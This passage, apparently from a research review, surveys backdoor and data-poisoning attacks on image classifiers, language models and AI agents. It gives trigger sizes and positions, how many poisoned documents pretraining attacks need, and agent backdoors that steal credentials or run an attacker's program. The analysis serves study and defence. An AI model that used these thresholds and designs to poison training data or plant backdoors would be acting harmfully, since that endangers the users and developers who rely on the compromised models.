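Adding more poisoned pictures doesn't make an attack effective in a setting it is unsuited to. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, the victim took a network trained on other pictures and retrained its last layer on 2,500 new ones. With 50, 100 and 250 poisoned pictures (the last being a tenth of the training data), the hidden-trigger attack succeeded 7%, 2% and 10% of the time, and the clean-label attack 5%, 2% and 1%.

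The pattern can also reverse when somebody defends the model. When Wu and colleagues retrained backdoored networks on a small set of clean pictures, a standard defence, attack success first rose with π and then fell sharply. In the clean-label attack with π = 5%, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean retraining pictures correctly, so retraining changed its weights very little. With π = 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and retraining changed its weights more.

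Wu and colleagues attribute this to the higher poison fraction, but there may be a simpler reason. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the training set, and a clean-label attacker poisons only the target class. If π is a fraction of the whole training set, then at 10% every picture of the target class carries the trigger. The network would then do badly on clean pictures of that class, having trained on none, and retraining would have an obvious fault to correct. Attacks that poison pictures from all the classes would not have this problem.

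### Larger and stronger triggers

Four of the five benchmarks found that larger triggers work better. Koffas gives the clearest numbers for pictures. With only ten poisoned pictures out of 50,000, 30 rounds of training and a square trigger in the middle, success depended heavily on the size of the square:

| Size of the square | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 × 8 pixels | 26.5% |
| 11 × 11 | 60.3% |
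| 14 × 14 | 81.0% |
| 17 × 17 | 89.9% |

The largest square covers 28% of a CIFAR-10 image, so it is easy to see. With at least 50 poisoned images, squares of every size worked well after enough training.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the hidden-trigger attack's success rate rose from 20% with a 3 × 3 patch to 33% with a 5 × 5 patch and 69% with the original 8 × 8 patch. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues concluded that trigger size affects success more than the poison fraction does. Wu and colleagues varied settings that control trigger strength, such as patch size or how strongly a pattern blends into the picture, and found a strong effect on success.

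Pang and colleagues found that trigger size mattered less than Koffas's results suggest. Enlarging the trigger from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels raised the success rate of most attacks by less than ten percentage points. The difference probably comes from the set-up. Pang's attacker trains the model and can keep adjusting the attack as long as clean accuracy drops by less than 3%, while Koffas's attacker has only ten poisoned pictures. Size seems to matter most when poisoned examples are scarce, which fits Koffas's own results with 50 or more pictures.

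Transparency had a much larger effect in Pang and colleagues' tests, where most attacks weakened sharply once the trigger was more than 60% transparent. This helps explain why a single pixel was often enough. The plain patch attack succeeded 95.1% of the time with one opaque pixel, but 72.4% of the time with a 3 × 3 patch at 80% transparency. If both triggers contrast equally with the picture, the single pixel is stronger because it moves the picture by a distance of 1, while the nine faint pixels move it by 0.2 × √9 = 0.6. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the researchers allowed a slightly larger loss of clean accuracy in the single-pixel test.

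Trigger size and strength are hard to separate in most of these experiments. When a square patch changes every pixel by the same amount, its strength is proportional to its side length, so Koffas's largest square is about twice as strong as the smallest. Flynn and colleagues later found that attack success can peak at a finite strength, so a stronger trigger isn't always more effective.

The trigger's shape also affects the success rate. When Pang and colleagues scattered the patch's nine pixels at random, the plain attack's success rate rose from 72.4% to 97.6%. Koffas found that scattered triggers worked better than squares at the larger sizes, and that a line of 64 pixels worked better than a square of 64 pixels. In the middle of the picture, the line's success rate averaged 76.1% and the square's 61.2%. Koffas attributes the difference to the way image networks slide small filters across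 the picture, since more filter positions touch the line than the square. In the middle of the picture, a 3 × 3 pixel filter touches the line in 128 positions and the square in 100. Koffas gives 136 for the line, which includes positions centred beyond the picture's edges. Koffas didn't test whether the extra positions cause the difference in success.

Outside image classification, the effect of trigger size depends on the network. In one of Koffas's text classifiers, with 75 poisoned film reviews, the attack's success rate rose steadily from 31.2% for a one-word trigger to 74.6% for a five-word trigger. In a second classifier, which keeps only the strongest response to any phrase in the review, the attack worked about equally well at every trigger length. For spoken words, the trigger was a tone too high for people to hear, and its duration made only a modest difference.

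### Position in training and position in the test

No single trigger position was best in every experiment. In one of Koffas's networks, the middle of the picture was the worst place for a small square and the best for a large one. The 8 × 8 square averaged 61.2% in the middle and about 64% in two opposite corners, while the 17 × 17 square averaged 94.7% in the middle and about 87% in those corners. In ResNet-18, the middle was consistently better for squares. In film reviews, the end was the worst place, partly because the classifier processed only the first 250 words, which cut off some of the triggers.

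Moving the trigger after training has a far larger effect. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) tested a network trained with the trigger in the bottom-right corner and found that the attack's success was sensitive to the trigger's position and brightness in the test pictures. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) reports the same result with nearly identical definitions, so it adds little independent evidence. Koffas confirmed the effect of position, finding that a square the network had learned in a corner worked less than 1% of the time in the middle of the picture.

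The effect of moving the trigger also depends on the network. Koffas changed the end of that network so that it averaged each feature over the whole picture, which discards much of the information about where a feature occurred. The backdoor then worked 46% to 48% of the time when the square was moved to the middle, although most other moves still defeated it. The same change worked better for sound. In one network, moving the tone from the beginning or end of a recording to the middle had left success rates below 9%, and averaging raised them to between 60% and 65%.

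Wu and colleagues found a different exception on CIFAR-10, where a patch learned in the top-left corner also worked in the top-right corner but not in the bottom corners. This same-row pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

An attack is more likely to keep working when its trigger is made stronger than when the trigger is moved. Wu and colleagues tested two attacks that spread a pattern over the whole picture. Once the training trigger was strong enough for the network to learn, stronger versions of the pattern tended to work at test time and weaker ones tended to fail. Chen and colleagues had relied on this when they trained with faint triggers and tested with clear ones.

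### Architecture, model size and data

Several studies found that some architectures are easier to attack than others, but they don't agree on a ranking. Pang and colleagues found ResNet the most vulnerable, then DenseNet, then VGG. Unlike VGG, an older design, ResNet and DenseNet have shortcuts that carry information past some of their layers, and the researchers suggested that these also carry the trigger onward. Wu and colleagues found partial support for this explanation. Three attacks whose triggers vary from picture to picture generally did worse on VGG than on networks with shortcuts. But the plain patch did especially well on VGG, and a blended pattern did about equally well on all three networks.

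Results for AlexNet, an even older network, conflict more sharply. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues found it more resistant than ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, but Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the hidden-trigger attack succeeded 69% of the time on a version of AlexNet and 18% on ResNet-18. Saha and colleagues had originally tested that attack on an AlexNet variant, so its settings may suit that network. If so, a ranking of architectures partly reflects which networks the attack's designers used.

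The evidence on model size is weaker. The benchmarks compare architectures that differ in size and in much else, so they can't isolate the effect of size. The averaging layer in Koffas's experiments also removed many of the networks' weights, but the results were mixed. One audio network lost nearly half its weights and became easier to attack with most triggers, while another lost about 77% and became harder to attack with an unbroken tone.

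In Pang and colleagues' tests, harder image datasets usually needed stronger triggers. A 3 × 3 patch at 80% transparency succeeded 72.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64.5% on CIFAR-100. On larger pictures from ten ImageNet classes, a 7 × 7 patch with the same transparency succeeded only 11.4% of the time, about what guessing would give, although it moves a picture more than twice as far from the original as the 3 × 3 patch did on CIFAR-10. An opaque 3 × 3 patch reached 90.0% on the same ImageNet pictures.

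### How fast networks learn the trigger

Wu and colleagues also tracked the loss during training. In most cases it fell faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones, and the gap widened with a higher poison fraction or a stronger trigger. The network seems to learn the simple link between trigger and label before it learns to recognize objects. With the plain patch, however, the loss on poisoned pictures sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, even though the backdoor worked well in the end. The researchers suspect that random changes to the training pictures disturb such a small patch. A defence that looks for examples the network learns unusually fast could therefore miss the plain patch, which is one of the oldest attacks.

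### Which findings hold up in newer tests

The warning that results depend on the setting has held up best. Abad, Krček and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and five attacks, on datasets ranging from MNIST to the full ImageNet. The defences' effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up, and some that did well on simple datasets did much worse on harder ones. Five years earlier, Schwarzschild and colleagues had found that the success of attacks was similarly sensitive to the set-up.

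The effects of size and position are less certain in newer kinds of model. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) attacked models that generate text about a picture. The researchers tried six positions and four patch sizes, from 15 × 15 to 30 × 30 pixels, and report that the attack stayed effective in every combination. These results cover only one attack, and they don't show what would happen with a very small trigger, because even the smallest patch had 225 pixels.

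Newer benchmarks measure more than the two usual percentages. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) examines how visible an attack is in the pictures, in the features the network computes from them, and in the network's weights. It also keeps the measurements for each configuration, so that other researchers can check the individual results behind an average.

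## What did experiments on language models add?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. It can write whole answers by repeating this prediction, so an attacker can aim for more than a wrong label. The trigger can also be a sentence's grammar or style instead of an inserted pattern. Experiments on these models also examined whether an attacker needs a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of poisoned examples, a question Schwarzschild and colleagues had raised with small images.

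### Triggers made of words, grammar and style

The simplest text trigger is a rare word or a meaningless string. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, gives the example of "tq", which makes a backdoored classifier label a positive sentence "negative". Other attackers add a fixed phrase. *Hidden Killer* (2021) pointed out that both kinds of trigger are easy to detect and block because they look out of place, and proposed using sentence structure as the trigger instead.

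*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack in which a paraphrasing model rewrites each poisoned sentence to open with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma, a subject and a verb phrase. "The audience applauded at the end" might become "When the film ended, the audience applauded." The meaning hardly changes, and no single word reveals the trigger. A related attack rewrites text in the style of the Bible or poetry and succeeds more than 90% of the time. *Turn the Combination Lock* (2021) used a learned combination of word substitutions and reported a success rate of nearly 100%.

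Triggers based on syntax or style are harder to notice than particular words, but *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) reports that attacks using them are less effective. A trigger such as an opening subordinate clause could also go off by accident, because ordinary writers use such clauses too.

These triggers don't fit the form x + αv, at least in the text itself, because nobody can add a word or a sentence structure at 20% strength. Some attackers don't need to add anything to the input. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models so that one person's natural voice was the trigger. Two of the models gave the attacker's output for 90.2% and 97.0% of new recordings of that person.

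Experiments on text classifiers still tend to poison a large share of the training data. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) puts triggers in 10% of the examples outside the target class. With two classes of equal size, that is π = 5% of the whole training set. The same share of a large language model's training data would be a very large amount of text.

### Measuring success without a target label

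An attack on a model that writes text needs a different test of success. If the attacker wants the model to produce gibberish, researchers can measure **perplexity**, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a language model acting as judge. Suppose a text has T tokens, and the judge gives probability pₜ to token t after reading the ones before it. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ).

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens. If every token gets a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. If half the tokens get 1/2 and the other half get 1/50, the perplexity is 10. Fluent text has low perplexity, and random characters have very high perplexity.

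Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity exceeded 100 under a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, compared the perplexity of texts that a model wrote with and without the trigger. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse. The results are not directly comparable because the first measure gives a success rate and the second an average increase.

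Souly and colleagues also trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger. This behavior is easier to interpret because the attack success rate is the share of triggered texts in which the model switches. The researchers tested similar-looking but incorrect triggers to check that the model responds only to the exact phrase.

The choice of measure can hide an effect. Zhang and colleagues tried to make models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. The classifier showed no consistent increase in unsafe answers, so the attack failed. But the trigger often made the models produce incoherent text.

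Perplexity can also measure damage to normal behaviour. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how much perplexity on clean text rises as the fraction of poisoned data grows, but they did not measure how well a backdoor worked.

### From instruction tuning to pretraining

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good answers. Many developers then use preference training, in which the model learns which of two answers people prefer. One common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

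After the early attacks on text classifiers, researchers began to poison the later stages of training. Souly and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned instruction-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors they had fine-tuned into models could survive later safety training. These attacks require access to fine-tuning data, which companies often select and check carefully, and which is much harder for an outsider to reach than web text.

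Zhang and colleagues therefore poisoned pretraining. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, or weights, on 100 billion tokens, and assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of those tokens. They argued that this was realistic because an attacker who edited Wikipedia at the right times could poison up to 0.27% of the data used for OLMo, an open language model. They formatted the poisoned documents as chats, using the formats of five other models because the attacker would not know which format the developer would use.

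The models then went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data, but they still produced gibberish in response to up to 100% of triggered prompts. A second backdoor, which made models repeat private text from their prompts, also survived, as did an attack that changed the models' stated beliefs without a trigger. Only the attempt to make the models give harmful answers failed.

The gibberish attack still worked when 0.001% of the training data, or about a million tokens, was poisoned. But all the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so changing the share of poison also changed its amount, and the experiment could not show which of the two mattered.

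### 250 documents at every model size

The distinction matters because developers generally train larger models on more text. If an attacker always needed to poison 0.1% of the training tokens, they would need a billion poisoned tokens in a training set of a trillion. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested whether the amount of poisoned text needed grows in proportion to the training set.

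The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model size and training set size, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

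Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 new passages, with and without the trigger. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table gives their approximate share of the training data for the models trained on the standard amount of text.

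| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked about equally well even when the share of poisoned documents in the training data fell by a factor of more than 20. Models of different sizes also began to respond to the trigger after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

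Model size and the amount of clean text both increase down the table, and their effects might cancel out. A larger model may learn from fewer examples, while more clean text may dilute the poison. The extra runs on half and twice the usual text help separate these effects because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping model size fixed. The attack worked about equally well in those runs, but they covered only the two smaller model sizes.

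A "near-constant" number could still grow somewhat with model size. The researchers tried only three numbers of documents, so the threshold for each model lies between 100 and 250. The largest model's threshold could be more than twice the smallest's and still fit the final results, although the similar progress during training makes so large a difference less likely.

Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this when poisoning is measured in tokens. Their gibberish attack was clearly effective with about a million poisoned tokens, but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with roughly 170,000 and worked with 420,000. But Zhang and colleagues' poisoned documents were much shorter, so the same number of tokens meant many more documents.

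An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimated that a comment posted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final training set. To get 250 poisoned documents into the set, an attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting.

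### What changes the number

Full pretraining is expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other conditions by resuming training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. This time, the trigger was three Latin-sounding words, which were meant to make the model continue in German.

A model trains on batches of examples and updates its weights once per batch. The researchers put poisoned examples in every batch, every second batch or every fifth, and these examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. For a given percentage, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of how much clean data came in between. In another test, they added poisoned examples at three points in the original training run, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. The attack worked equally well at each point, although the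 model had seen four times as much clean data by the third point as by the first.

When each poisoned batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues guessed that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates, or gradient steps, on poisoned data, but they left this explanation for later work to test. A hundred poisoned examples contribute to ten updates if they are spread over ten batches, but only two if they are in two batches. In a realistic attack, a few hundred poisoned documents would be so thinly scattered that almost every one would fall in a different batch, so the number of documents would be nearly the same as the number of updates on poisoned data.

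The number of poisoned examples needed varied widely within the same study. When every example in a batch was poisoned, a strong attack on Pythia took about four batches of 1,024 examples each. That is about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. The two attacks had different goals, so the share of poisoned examples in each batch may not explain the whole difference.

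The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless questions with answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They also used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

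The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered far more. On a training set of 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest, which was a sixteenth as large. The model apparently needs more updates when each one is smaller.

The order of the data also mattered. With Llama, the attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly through fine-tuning. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor when they all came at the beginning, but not when they all came at the end. More clean fine-tuning before the poison also raised the number of poisoned examples needed. This is an exception to the main finding, since the amount of clean data did affect the attack, and Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for it.

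### Does the backdoor survive further training?

Most of these tests measured the backdoor soon after the model had seen the poison. When Souly and colleagues continued to train Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, but they found no clear rule. For example, one backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger by the end.

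Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and in Pythia it fell almost to zero. But this test favoured the defender, who had to know that the backdoor involved German.

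Souly and colleagues did not put their models with the gibberish backdoor through realistic post-training, so their study does not show that 250 documents would be enough to compromise a finished chatbot. Zhang and colleagues provide the closest evidence that a gibberish backdoor can survive post-training, but they tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

Later experiments gave mixed results on whether clean training removes backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data gave an attack success rate above 90%, but DPO on clean data then deactivated the backdoor. Krčo and colleagues also found that clean fine-tuning removed their voice-activated backdoors. But *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) found that clean reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers,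 can strengthen a backdoor. Less than 1% of the fine-tuning data in that study was poisoned, and the models almost never showed the attacker's behaviour before reinforcement learning. A low attack success rate partway through training therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model is safe.

### Tests with more complex behaviour

Gibberish is a simple goal because the attacker doesn't care exactly what the model writes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not by itself show that an attacker could teach a frontier model to steal data. In 2026, two groups tested more complex behaviours in agents, which are models that can run commands or use other software.

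In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026, while otherwise doing what the user asked. They trained 161 models, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The number of poisoned examples again predicted the backdoor's success better than their share of the training data did. No model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half the training data was poisoned, and the backdoor became common only with about 1,000 or more.

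This supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters most, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The threshold was roughly ten times as high as for the German switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The behaviour was more complex, which may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different models and training settings. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

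Clean data instead helped limit the misbehavior to requests with the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 misbehaved that rarely.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) present the stronger challenge to the 250-document result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned the models into agents through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The trigger, either a rare string or a file path containing the word "anthropic", was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program.

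They first poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. When the trigger was the file path, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent trained on the prose documents ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the agent trained on sample conversations. The attack was less reliable than the 92.7% figure suggests, since the agent ran the command in only 50.9% of individual attempts. When the trigger was the rare string, the agent trained on the prose documents ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts.

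The path backdoor became much more effective during post-training. The attack's success rate on the largest model averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model the format of the agent's conversations. Larger models were more vulnerable to the same poisoned data. After all training stages, the success rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest.

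Hu and colleagues then tried 250 documents in five runs across all three model sizes, and the attack never worked. These documents had about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much text as those of Souly and colleagues. But even with 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more text than Souly and colleagues used, the attack succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts.

Fixing the number of poisoned documents didn't give a stable result either. Each model was trained on an amount of text suited to its size. With the rare string as trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the final success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each setting was run only once, and results at the higher poison fraction had varied widely between runs, so these figures can't establish a trend. They do show that the near-constant number of poisoned documents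 needed to produce gibberish may not carry over to an agent that has to run a particular command.

The attack that worked on 92.7% of prompts used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack. At the estimated 0.13% chance of inclusion, an attacker would need to comment on nearly 400 million web pages to get that many into the training data.

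## Why did the experiments not explain the attacks?

In the experiments on language models, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model write gibberish, while 2,500 almost never made an agent run the attacker's command. Nobody could have calculated either result beforehand. With an explanation of backdoor attacks, researchers could calculate when an attack must succeed and when it must fail, including in cases nobody has tried.

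This kind of calculation is possible for a linear classifier. In the two-dimensional example, the weights (1, 1) give the source point a score of −3, so an upward trigger fails if its strength α is below 3 and succeeds if α is above 3. But this calculation requires knowing the weights. A full explanation also has to predict which weights training will produce from a given dataset, trigger and poison fraction, which is much harder.

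An explanation is more convincing if it also predicts an unexpected result, such as the finding by Flynn and colleagues that a stronger trigger in the training data can weaken the attack.

### Six open questions

The experiments answered the basic questions about backdoors only for the cases that researchers had tried.

| Question | What experiments found | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Is a backdoor possible? | Attacks worked on many kinds of model, including logistic regression | Whether any accurate model is safe from them |
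| Which trigger is best? | Two 3 × 3 patches in the same attack had success rates of 86% and 2% | Which property of a patch makes the difference |
| How strong must it be? | Larger and less transparent triggers usually worked better | The smallest strength that works on a given dataset |
| How many poisoned examples does it take? | Successful attacks used anything from five to about 500,000 | How the number depends on the model, the data and the attacker's goal |
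| Why does clean accuracy survive? | It usually fell by a few percentage points at most | When an attack must damage it |
| Can anyone find the backdoor? | Defences that worked in one set-up often failed in another | Whether some backdoors escape every test |

In 2023, Wang and colleagues asked which trigger direction works best at a given strength and how weak a successful trigger can be. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues wrote in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) that it was still an open question how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

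### What researchers said about the gap

The survey *Backdoor Learning* calls explaining how backdoors work a "holy grail" problem. It reports that researchers had not carefully studied why a backdoor can form or what happens inside a model when the trigger appears. They designed most triggers by rules of thumb, considering whether a trigger worked and whether people could see it, but not how few poisoned examples it needed.

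Papers that tried to provide a theory describe a similar gap. Two years after Manoj and Blum pointed out the lack of theory, Wang and colleagues wrote that nobody had settled how to choose an effective trigger. They found useful insights in the work of Manoj and Blum and of one other group, but noted that neither theory offered a way to measure how effective a given attack is. According to Peinemann and colleagues, theory could not establish whether and when an attack will succeed, "not even for linear models". In May 2026, Flynn and colleagues still found most work empirical or limited to low-dimensional bounds.

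*The Eminence in Shadow*, from December 2025, calls most attacks "engineering-driven" rather than "theory-driven", meaning that researchers try triggers until one works and then report it. The paper lists three drawbacks of this approach: it gives little insight into where a model is fragile, it uses more poisoned data than necessary, and it produces triggers that fail on models other than the one they were tuned for. The approach may also make attacks harder to explain, because an explanation has to account for failures too, and the literature contains few of them if researchers mostly report the triggers that worked. Liu and colleagues and Turner and colleagues were useful exceptions, since they described designs that did not work.

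Apart from the survey, all these statements come from papers that go on to offer a theory, so their authors had a reason to stress the lack of one. The remark about linear models is too strong if taken literally, because Manoj and Blum had already proved when a backdoor is possible for several kinds of linear classifier. Peinemann and colleagues make a narrower complaint, which is easier to defend, that earlier guarantees needed many poisoned examples, a large share of the training data, or an attacker who knew all of the clean data. The survey offers no theory, and its verdict is much the same.

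### Mathematics for a different attacker

Before 2017, researchers' mathematical theory of data poisoning dealt with attackers who want to make a model less accurate overall. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) worked out where to place a single poisoned example to do a lot of damage. A support vector machine separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. Its solution changes smoothly when one training example moves slightly, so the attacker can calculate which small move most increases the loss on a separate set of examples, make that move, and repeat.

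Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training pictures. In the runs they show, one poisoned picture raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. But this is only a method of attack, so it doesn't establish a limit on what a cleverer attacker could do.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, looked for such a limit. Their defender discards training examples that lie too far from the centre of their class, then trains on the rest with a convex loss, such as the one an SVM uses. The argument has two main steps. With enough data and a suitably restrained model, the loss on new inputs is close to the loss on the clean training examples. That loss cannot exceed the total loss on clean and poisoned examples together, because no example has a negative loss. The worst damage is therefore at most about

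max over P of min over w of [loss of w on the clean examples + loss of w on P],

where w is the model's weights, P is any set of poisoned examples that gets past the filter, and both losses are divided by the number of clean examples. The estimate also assumes that the filter removes few clean examples that matter.

How much damage poisoning could do depended heavily on the data. For telling ones from sevens, with a filter that knew the true class centres, the researchers calculated that no attack could push the error above about 7%, even if the attacker added poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean data. For film reviews, adding only 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%. The limit for digits also depended on the filter knowing the true centres. When the filter had to estimate them from data that included the 30% poison, an attack raised the error to 40%.

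This kind of limit gives almost no protection against a backdoor. A classifier can get 95% of clean digits right, which is within a 7% limit on ordinary errors, and still give the target label to 97% of triggered ones. An attacker who wants to make the expression above large needs poisoned examples that no single model can fit together with the clean data, whereas a backdoor attacker needs one model to fit both, because otherwise either the backdoor or the clean accuracy would suffer.

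Steinhardt and colleagues state explicitly that they studied attacks on overall performance, not on particular inputs. Manoj and Blum make the same distinction between older models of malicious noise and backdoors. Neither group claims that this difference delayed a theory of backdoors, but the inference is plausible because the older theory placed limits on the damage to overall performance, which a backdoor attacker tries to leave unchanged.

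### Deep networks and tangled experiments

The older results also depend on convexity. A convex loss has a single valley, so every successful training run ends at the same lowest loss. The loss of a deep network has many valleys, and the one where training ends depends on the data, their order and the random starting weights. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) measured how a backdoor changes the weights of simple models, but left the same measurement for deep networks as an unsolved problem, because the effect of a weight in a deep network depends on its layer.

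A lack of convexity can't be the full explanation, however, because the usual losses for linear models are convex, and Peinemann and colleagues found the theory lacking for those models too.

The design of the experiments probably contributed too, although this is also an inference. Many changed several things at once, such as a patch's size and strength, or the amounts of clean and poisoned data. Changing only one factor isolates that factor's effect, but the result holds only for the chosen values of the others. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five settings for each of six factors make 15,625 combinations, even without repeated runs, which is more than the 11,492 pairs of attack and defence in the largest benchmark.

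Wu and colleagues, who built that benchmark, suggested another cause. New attacks and defences were appearing so quickly that their number no longer showed how much progress the field had made, and Wu and colleagues warned that this might keep people from studying why backdoors work. They did not test this, but it fits the incentives, because researchers can publish a new attack that beats the latest defence whether or not anyone understands it.

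### Security without a mechanism

Security researchers did not need an explanation, because a single network that reads a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign proves that the weakness exists. No theory could strengthen that proof, and it is enough to justify checking training data or refusing models from unknown sources.

Observation alone also led to defences. *Backdoor Learning* describes one that shrinks or flips every picture before the model processes it, because researchers had noticed that slightly changed triggers often stop working. Another removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures. Wu and colleagues consider the insight their experiments gave into the mechanisms of backdoor learning their most important contribution. But the patterns they found had exceptions, and without knowing why the patterns held, researchers could not predict where the exceptions would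 occur.

Some theory also existed. By 2018, researchers had proved conditions under which a defence called spectral signatures separates most poisoned examples from clean ones. From 2020, researchers developed certified defences, many of which add random noise to the data to guarantee that no trigger below a certain size can change the model's answer. According to the survey, these defences generally do worse in practice than those without guarantees, because real situations seldom meet their assumptions. A guarantee against small triggers also does not explain why larger ones succeed.

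Defenders need theory more than attackers do, because an attacker needs only one success, while someone who calls a defence safe is also making a claim about attacks that nobody has invented yet. Steinhardt and colleagues argued in 2017 that the possible attacks are almost limitless, so success against known attacks can't show that a defence will survive the next one. The survey supports this with later results, reporting that new attacks designed with the defences in mind got past almost every defence that lacked a guarantee.

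### Shortcuts, memories and overfitting

Researchers did have informal explanations for backdoors, and three of them are common enough to test by asking what each one predicts.

**Shortcut learning** means a network relies on whatever pattern predicts the label most easily. A white square is easier to recognise than a bird, so the network uses the square. If this is right, an attack should get stronger when the rest of the picture is harder to use, and Turner and colleagues found that it does. Networks should also learn poisoned examples sooner than clean ones. Wu and colleagues found this in most cases, but not always with the plain patch.

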